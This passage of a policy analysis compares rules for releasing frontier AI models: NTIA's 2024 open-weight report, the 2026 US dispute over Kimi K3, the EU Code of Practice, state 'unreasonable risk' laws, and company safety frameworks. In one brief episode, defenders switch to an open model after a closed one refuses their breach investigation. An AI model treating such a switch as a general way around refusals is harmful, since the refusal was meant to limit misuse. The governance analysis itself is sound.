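| Because estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis or something similar | 0.59 |

Surveyed experts supported red lines and risk thresholds almost equally, but they favoured a pause when a model crosses a red line and further examination when it exceeds a risk threshold. On average they were neutral on Koessler and colleagues' claim that unreliable estimates rule out a strict rule, so the survey neither supports nor undermines that part of the proposal.

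The results do not show that experts prefer vetoes to net balancing. Schuett and colleagues never asked participants to choose between them, and someone could consistently support red lines for the worst abilities and cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They also did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, and the questionnaire uses several of its definitions. Participants answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 releases, at a time when a red line would not yet have stopped a product that people were waiting for.

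Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56). They strongly opposed limits set solely by AI companies (−1.43) and mildly opposed limits set solely by governments (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

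Private-sector participants differed from the rest on two points that matter for open weights. They leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while the others leaned in favour (0.52). They were also roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others supported this step (0.70), which is central to Koessler and colleagues' proposal. Only about a fifth of the participants who named a sector worked in business, so the private-sector averages come from a small group.

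## The United States government and open weights: from the 2024 NTIA report to the 2026 dispute

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted people outside the AI companies to have a say in setting limits. The American government has twice considered how to treat open-weight models. In 2024 it decided to monitor them and keep the option of restricting them later. In August 2026 it left them out of its testing programme for advanced AI, after an argument about whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

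### The 2024 report

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study, collected 332 public comments, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons.

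NTIA considered only marginal risks, and applied the same test to benefits. A risk or benefit counted if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are open than when a comparable model is closed.
2. It is greater than with smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future models, over and above the open models already released.

The first condition changes the calculation for the invented model. Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would save 200 more people a year through medical research, because hosting keeps only 80% of the benefit. Publishing would also cause 36 more expected deaths a year if an attack would kill a million people, or 3,600 more if it would kill 100 million. NTIA's method compares these differences, so it favours open weights in the million-death case and hosting in the 100-million-death case.

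The third condition creates a moving baseline, which allows risk creep. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. But such a model would have almost no marginal risk under the third condition, and NTIA did not propose another test that would catch it.

NTIA worried that people who could not build an advanced model, or trick a closed one into helping them make weapons, could retrain an open one and share it. However, it wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help than the internet, and that materials and laboratory skill might be bigger obstacles than information. The first judgment soon became outdated. By 2026, Meta and OpenAI had both rated models as high-risk in biology before safeguards.

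NTIA expected open models to help attackers write deceptive emails and find software flaws, and to help defenders find the same flaws. It also counted safety research and outside audits among the benefits of openness. NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast for it to say whether open weights would strengthen attacks more than defence, or whether the risks outweighed the benefits overall.

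NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. The evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and a ban would have prevented researchers from gathering more. When it published the report, NTIA presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

The plan relied on closed models for early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". The government would have to detect a danger and act within it. NTIA admitted that, without better monitoring, the evidence might arrive too late.

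### Whether one risk could trigger restrictions

NTIA wanted the government to be able to restrict future models if the risks of open weights "sufficiently outweigh the benefits". Elsewhere it wrote that the marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Both phrases describe net balancing with a margin in favour of openness. If $R$ is the extra harm from publishing the weights, $B$ the extra benefit and $m$ the margin, the government would consider restrictions only if

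$$R - B > m.$$

In the invented example, the extra harm exceeds the extra benefit if an attack would kill more than about 5.6 million people. NTIA would require a higher figure, but it did not say how much higher.

NTIA recommended that the government track each risk separately, with its own warning signs and thresholds, and consider acting when any one risk crossed its threshold. An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. An agency would ask how much education someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The answers give 16 combinations, and restricting access to models is among the options in 11 of them. Restricting access is the only option listed if an average person could make the weapon and the law already controlled the materials tightly.

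This grid omits benefits, as a veto would, but it did not require the agency to use any of the listed options. NTIA said the grid illustrated a process and did not recommend particular thresholds, and it wanted the government to consider benefits fully when setting the actual thresholds. Help with biological weapons alone could therefore have led the agency to consider restrictions, but would not have required it to impose them.

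### Voluntary tests instead of monitoring

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI strategy his administration published that July encouraged open-weight models. It had three "pillars", including faster innovation and more AI infrastructure, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

The current federal policy on testing comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order addresses cybersecurity risks and encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. The order expressly disclaims any intent to require a licence or approval before publication. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government's early access can last up to 30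 days before release.

The order thus contains neither a veto nor a rule for balancing, and a developer may release a model that does badly in the tests. In practice, the government has had more influence over closed models than the order suggests. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that companies responded by taking more interest in open models. Restricting only closed models may therefore push some users towards models that nobody can monitor.

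### Kimi K3 and the July dispute

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for one type of programming, The Wire China reports. The ranking did not measure dangerous abilities, but it suggested that NTIA would have little time to spot a danger before it reached open models. Even if American officials had spotted one in time, they could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights. NTIA had warned in 2024 that the risks would persist despite American restrictions if other countries did not adopt similar ones.

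Four days later, Axios reported that officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. These included limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, according to the summary of the report in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their technology.

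Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, replied that the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led an industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories, and PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if it is open, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

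OpenAI signed within days, despite its earlier warnings. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign. OpenAI's position may have been consistent, because it had called for a national framework for evaluating models and had said that China's progress was no argument against openness.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed stricter chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,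 open or closed.

Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the mandatory tests. If the government only published the results, almost any model could still be released. If failure blocked release, the tests would act as a conditional veto, and an open-weight model that failed might never meet the condition. Amodei can therefore oppose a ban on open weights as a category and still support a rule that would keep the most capable models closed. That makes his critics' concern about competition reasonable, but their concern does not show that he is wrong about the danger. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because people who run open models need chips.

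The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves a different gap. This could work for common kinds of fraud, where early cases show what needs fixing, but with an engineered pandemic, the first demonstrated harm might be the catastrophe the protections should have prevented.

### Attack and defence in cyber and biology

Much of the dispute is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

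Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July break-in after a closed one had blocked the work. This is evidence for the signatories' view in cybersecurity. According to The Indian Express, the closed model was probably Claude Fable 5, and the open one was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The case shows that a defender may urgently need a model that won't refuse, and that an open model can meet that need. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers can download GLM 5.2 too. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their access programmes. But a company that isn't already in such a programme may have to wait for approval during an attack, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model immediately.

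The balance is probably worse in biology than in cybersecurity. If a defender uses a model to find a flaw in a widely used program before an attacker does, the repair can reach many computers over the internet within days. If an attacker releases a biological virus whose cases double every week, one case becomes about a thousand after ten weeks and about a million after twenty. A defender with the same model might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

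Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as evidence of how long a defence takes. American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, about a year after the outbreak began, so a defence can begin to arrive sooner than his term "multi-year" suggests. But the virus had spread around the world by then, and vaccinating most people took much longer.

The other half of his argument, that an attack would be quick, is a forecast about future models. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests could measure how much a model helps with an attack, but someone would have to estimate separately how fast a country would produce and distribute a vaccine.

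### Why someone might choose a different rule for each

In a personal article for Mint, V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, opposes a general ban on open models. He argues that attackers already have copies of the existing ones, and that a ban would mostly punish honest users and return control to a few large laboratories and their governments. For most harms he prefers better security and faster repairs. He makes an exception for biology, where he wants international limits on what developers may release, because a biological virus, unlike a computer virus, cannot be blocked and patched once it is loose.

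This position applies net balancing to cyber risk and a veto to biological risk, which is consistent because the two risks differ. In cybersecurity, the main benefit and the main risk are of the same kind. If an open model enabled 100 extra attacks a year and helped defenders prevent 130 similar ones, there would be 30 fewer attacks a year. An assessor could compare these figures without having to weigh medical research against the risk of a pandemic. Cyberattacks are also frequent enough for defenders to learn from them. In biology, there may be no earlier cases to learn from before a catastrophic attack, and better research tools may not produce a defence in time.

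Nageswaran considers the objection that it is too late for biology as well, because capable models are already public. He replies that the main protection was the difficulty of using the knowledge, not its secrecy, since much of it is in books and papers. Each new open model permanently reduces that difficulty a little. Slowing the most dangerous releases could therefore still be useful, provided that later models give attackers more help than earlier ones.

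Nageswaran also points out that a model cannot supply a pathogen, synthetic genes or a laboratory. This supports strict controls on the physical steps, which he considers the most important remaining barrier. It also weakens the case for a veto somewhat, because a dangerous model would add less risk if the controls worked well. He wants both the controls and a veto, since automated laboratories are making the physical work easier too.

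The distinction between the domains is not absolute. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or power supplies could kill people before anyone repaired the flaw, and some equipment is hard to update. Someone who uses net balancing for ordinary cyber risk could still want a veto for the worst attacks, like the one in OpenAI's framework.

A more practical difficulty is that developers publish whole models, not separate cyber and biology versions. If GLM 5.2 had failed a biological veto, Zhipu could not have published it, and Hugging Face would have needed another model for its investigation. A developer could avoid this loss if it could remove the dangerous biological ability and leave the rest intact. OpenAI tried something similar by filtering gpt-oss's training data, but this did not clearly reduce the model's biological abilities. Amodei mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio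 on "modular training strategies". Until such methods work reliably, a biological veto will sometimes block models that would be useful for cyber defence.

### What the government has decided since

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies that the voluntary tests would not include open-weight models. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI discussed the rules with the officials. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

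The government had not published the rules, and accounts of the exemption differ. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, says it covers open models from American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open models are exempt too. The difference may have little practical effect, because only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities fall within the programme, according to Ramkumar. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

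Officials defended the light approach by pointing to the benefits of AI. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that regulation would "strangle growth" and quickly become obsolete. This argument resembles the benefit side of a net balance, but the government did not publish an estimate of the risks to weigh against the benefits. Exempting a whole category before testing is also the opposite of Amodei's proposal to let tests show whether open models pose a greater risk.

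The exemption also fits poorly with the difference between the cyber and biological domains. The programme would not cover an open-weight model with dangerous biological abilities, both because the model's weights are open and because the programme's entry test concerns cyber abilities. Government scientists can still examine such a model, as NIST did with Kimi K3's cyber abilities, but perhaps only after its release.

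On the day of the White House meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They worried that case-by-case restrictions would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. Their proposal would give developers clearer rules, but it would not cover future Chinese models, such as the next version of Kimi.

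The government has since acted mainly on chips. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). The restriction is close to what Amodei wanted on exports. It may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it sets no condition for publishing them.

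By 18 November, officials were also considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and would have to say so on its website. Officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies. A disclosure rule might make American businesses less dependent on Chinese models, but it would not hinder an attacker, who could download the same weights without disclosing it.

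## Legal tests: the EU Code of Practice and "unreasonable risk" in American states

The American government tests some AI models before release, but a developer can release a model whatever the results. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to keep the risks at an acceptable level. The legislatures of California and New York also passed bans on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", but neither ban survived. A court applying the "unreasonable risk" test would probably have weighed a model's benefits, which the European test doesn't mention.

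### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how companies can meet their duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show that it complies with the Act in other ways.

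A company that signs has to take these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
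3. **Compare each risk with its tiers.** A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined at least partly by what the model can do. The company sets the tiers itself and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may use a different kind of limit only for risks outside the main four.
4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin allows for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that users get round.
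5. **Decide whether to proceed.** The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

This is a conditional veto. It covers development and internal use as well as release, so a company can't comply by restricting an unacceptable model to its own staff.

The Code requires companies to find both "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" acceptable. A good result in cybersecurity therefore can't make up for a bad one in biology, and a model can pass every separate limit and still fail. Suppose a company allows each of the four main risks to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and allows 3 in 100,000 in total. A model that adds 0.9 in 100,000 for each risk meets all four limits, but its total of 3.6 in 100,000 is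 too high. The Code doesn't explain how to combine the risks. Marta Ziosi, who helped draft it, and her colleagues later found that companies' own frameworks include little or nothing about the total.

The Code doesn't set the size of the safety margin either. It requires the hypothetical developer to account for uncertainty about uplift, but doesn't require it to use the upper end of the range, where the hosted model fails. The developer could therefore reasonably argue that the model passes or that it fails.

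The Code's largest gap is that it doesn't define "acceptable". Each company describes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The rule requiring a tier the model hasn't reached is of limited help, because nothing in the Code makes reaching a tier a reason to refuse release. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached both cyber thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company using those thresholds as its tiers under the Code would have to add a third, higher tier before releasing such a model, but the company decides what safeguards each tier calls for and whether they are enough.

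### Whether benefits can count

The acceptance test refers only to risks. A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to show that the model is useful. Where the list of risk types is in doubt, the Code refers to the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm and leaves out benefits.

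The Code mentions benefits mainly in its introductory recitals, which encourage methods that reduce risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as biosecurity safeguards that don't unduly restrict medical research. As with the similar passage in Meta's framework, this can affect the choice of safeguards but not the risk limit.

Benefits could still affect the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code with its appendices, lists the balance between attack and defence among the factors that can create a systemic risk. A company could therefore argue that a model helps defenders so much that it adds little cyber risk. That argument concerns the size of the cyber risk itself, and it wouldn't help a model that failed on biology.

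A company could also choose a looser limit because it expects its models to be valuable, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this. But its signatories agree to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the AI Office would have good grounds to object to a limit based mainly on benefits. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company explains why the benefits of its models justify the risks. To comply with the Code, a company with such a policy would also have to argue, without appealing to benefits, that the risks are acceptable.

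### Open weights under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The safety chapter of the final Code has no general exemption for open weights, so a company that publishes a powerful model's weights has to pass the same acceptance test as one that hosts the model.

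The test is harder to pass with open weights. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned form of release, including against people who retrain the model. When the company tests the model, it must match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios and retrain the model where necessary, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Code also lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard. The invented developer could host its model under the Code, but it couldn't publish the weights unless it changed its limit or found safeguards that survived retraining.

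Marginal risk plays a smaller part than it did in the release of Inkling. A company doesn't have to protect a model's weights against theft if a more capable open-weight model already exists, which is sensible because a thief could download the better model. A company may also skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.

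A series of minor increases could add up to a large one if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code largely prevents this by requiring that a reference model either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. A model that skipped part of the assessment probably wouldn't qualify. Under either concession, a company must still decide whether the risks are acceptable.

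The reporting deadline is a weakness for open-weight models. A company must give the AI Office its report on a model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. It doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. If the office found a serious mistake in the report, the company could take a hosted model offline. If it had published the weights, it could stop distributing them but couldn't recall copies that others had already downloaded.

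### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. With an open-weight model, the Commission might have to begin its evaluation before receiving the company's report, which may arrive only on the day of release.

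On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He cited the Commission's strongest powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

It doesn't appear to have used these powers by the start of December. The only enforcement reported so far is requests for information. The AI Office first sent these on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and reportedly went to developers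 of some of the most advanced models. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission would block a popular model. The Commission also needs staff who can challenge a company's technical case. When the Code appeared, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Without enough specialists, the AI Office would have to rely heavily on a company's own judgment that its risks were acceptable.

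Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies outright from selling or operating AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers could do this because they could define the prohibited product. A model that might help with a biological weapon is also useful for ordinary research, so a similar ban would need to specify how much help is too much.

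### The bans in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have set a limit for the whole range of catastrophic harm. It would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

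Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the bill required a developer's safety plan to cover the original model, changes made to it after training, and models derived from it. A developer that published weights would therefore have had to consider what others could turn the model into. Developers also had to take reasonable care in their tests and show that the risk was not unreasonable.

New York came closer to putting such a ban into practice. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Under the law, a large developer could not release a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

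New York's wording leaves more room for an argument about marginal risk. The test in California's bill was whether the model would cause or enable harm, while the test in New York's law was whether deploying it would "create" the risk. Under New York's test, a developer whose model was no more dangerous than one already available could have argued that deploying it created almost no new risk.

The signed law also required developers to put safeguards in place before deployment. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson called these duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. But Hochul had negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version removed the ban on deployment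 and a yearly outside audit. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

### Balancing inside the ban

Both bans read like vetoes, because one kind of critical harm was enough to stop a release and neither had an exception for especially useful models. But to apply them, a developer would have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable, and in American negligence law that usually means weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it.

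Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Let $P$ be the probability of an accident, $L$ the harm it would cause and $B$ the burden of a precaution that would prevent it. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P L.$$

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, also calls a risk unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act. Under this test, a risk that would otherwise be too high can be reasonable if the release has large enough benefits.

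In the invented example, the developer could take the precaution of hosting its model instead of publishing the weights. With the figures from the comparison under NTIA's method, $B$ is the 200 lives a year that would be lost because hosting would rule out some medical research. $PL$ is the expected number of deaths a year that hosting would prevent: 36 if an attack would kill a million people, or 3,600 if it would kill 100 million. Publishing the weights would therefore be negligent only in the second case.

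The developer's own biological limit rules out publication in both cases. To obey the legal ban, the developer would also have to estimate the death toll and the value of the research, which a veto is supposed to make unnecessary. Hand's formula is also more lenient than ALARP with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. In the million-death case, hosting costs about 5.6 times as much as the harm it prevents, so ALARP would require hosting but Hand's formula would not.

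The result could change if a court counted only the developer's own costs as the burden and ignored the patients who would benefit from the research. Hosting the model might then cost the developer very little, since the developer could charge for access, and publishing the model could be negligent even in the million-death case. Whether a ban on unreasonable risk favours openness therefore depends on whose losses the court counts.

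Deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" doesn't always involve weighing costs or benefits, either. Since 2016, the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required regulators to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs. A court could have read the AI bans the same way, although Congress had to write that instruction into the chemicals law, which suggests the phrase alone doesn't exclude costs. JD Supra noted that New York's law left the meaning of "unreasonable" to later regulation or litigation.

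The European and American tests both depend on a vague word, but different people would have decided what it meant. A company that signs the EU Code has to write down its criteria and send them to the AI Office before it releases the model. Under the American bans, a developer would have made its own judgment, and a court might have rejected it years later. Courts have long experience of judging whether someone took reasonable care, but they usually do so after an accident, which is of little use if the accident is a pandemic.

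### Laws that leave the release rule to the developer

The American states that regulate frontier models now require companies to describe their safety rules without telling them when to refuse a release.

| Law | Status | Legal condition for release | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Amended in March 2026 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Every year |
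| New York RAISE Act, final version | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | None | Every year from 2028 |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes these as risks of killing or injuring at least 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The full duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and smaller frontier developers only have to publish a simpler report.

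Illinois's law follows the same approach and adds audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks by the day it deploys a new model. From 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor to examine it every year. The law firm Akerman compares the law to rules on selling shares, because auditors check whether companies follow their published protocols, and Illinois doesn't decide which models are good or bad.

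An auditor's findings therefore depend on what the company has promised. Version 2 of Meta's framework allows the company to release a high-risk model only after validating the safeguards. An auditor could ask for the test results and report a breach if there were none. At Anthropic, an auditor could check whether the company had explained its judgment of benefits and risks and whether it had kept its narrower promises about safeguards. The auditor would have no overall limit against which to measure the risk.

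A company can also change its promises, but Illinois requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could have removed its pause rule under this law as long as it explained why. The delay between a change and the next yearly audit could also matter, because a company might release several models in that time.

The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says the state's attorney general enforces the law. A company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may matter more to a company that depends on the trust of customers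 and investors.

These laws define catastrophic risk partly in marginal terms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that all three states exclude risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A model that repeats a textbook therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under these laws. In California, the information must be publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company can't cite a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it might not apply when a model helps troubleshoot a particular experiment.

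Illinois appears to be the latest state to pass a law of this kind, and no federal statute appears to set a condition for releasing a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law requires a state agency to list federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's on reporting incidents, reducing catastrophic risk and outside audits. A company could meet the state's requirements by complying with the listed federal rules. If Congress adopted a release test, Illinois, which has none, could accept compliance with it as evidence that a company was managing its risks.

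## What the cases share and what each rule gives developers reason to do

In nearly all the cases so far, the company that wants to release a model also measures the model's risks and judges whether they are acceptable. The company therefore has a reason to look for a favourable answer, and it can reach one in different ways under a veto and under net balancing.

### The cases side by side

The table adds four large developers to the cases already described. Their rules come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Some of the wording for Amazon and Microsoft comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025.

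| Case | What triggers a block | Do safeguards lift it? | Absolute or marginal risk | Do benefits count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Yes | Marginal, with a moving baseline | Not against a limit | Chief AI Officer |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in a tracked area | Yes | Fixed baseline for biology, but rivals' models can affect the safeguards required | Not against a limit | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision |
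| Anthropic | No set level of risk; a promise to delay in two situations involving automated AI research | Yes | Both | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Thinking Machines | No published limit | A more restricted form of release can | Marginal | Only in preferring openness | The company |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a critical or tracked capability level | Yes, if they bring the risk to "an acceptable level" | Partly marginal | Benefits of open weights can replace protection against theft | "The appropriate governance function" |
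| Microsoft | A high or critical rating for a tracked ability | Yes, if the rating falls to "low or medium" | Marginal, "over and above currently available tools" | As an extra condition, in the 2025 version | Executives in charge of AI governance, in the 2025 version |
| Amazon | The model reaches a Critical Capability Threshold | Yes; until then, "we will not deploy the model" | Marginal | Not mentioned in the release rule | Senior leadership |
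| xAI | "Each identified systemic risk" or the total is unacceptable | Yes | Absolute | No longer mentioned | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | Any systemic risk, or the total, is unacceptable | Yes | Mainly absolute | No | The company; the Commission can intervene |
| NTIA's 2024 proposal | Risks of open weights "sufficiently outweigh the benefits" | Only by reducing the risks in the balance | Marginal | Yes | The government |
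| Dropped bans in California and New York | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Yes | Absolute in California, arguably marginal in New York | Probably, in deciding what is unreasonable | The developer, then possibly a court |

Most of the developers use a conditional veto and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has added a document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

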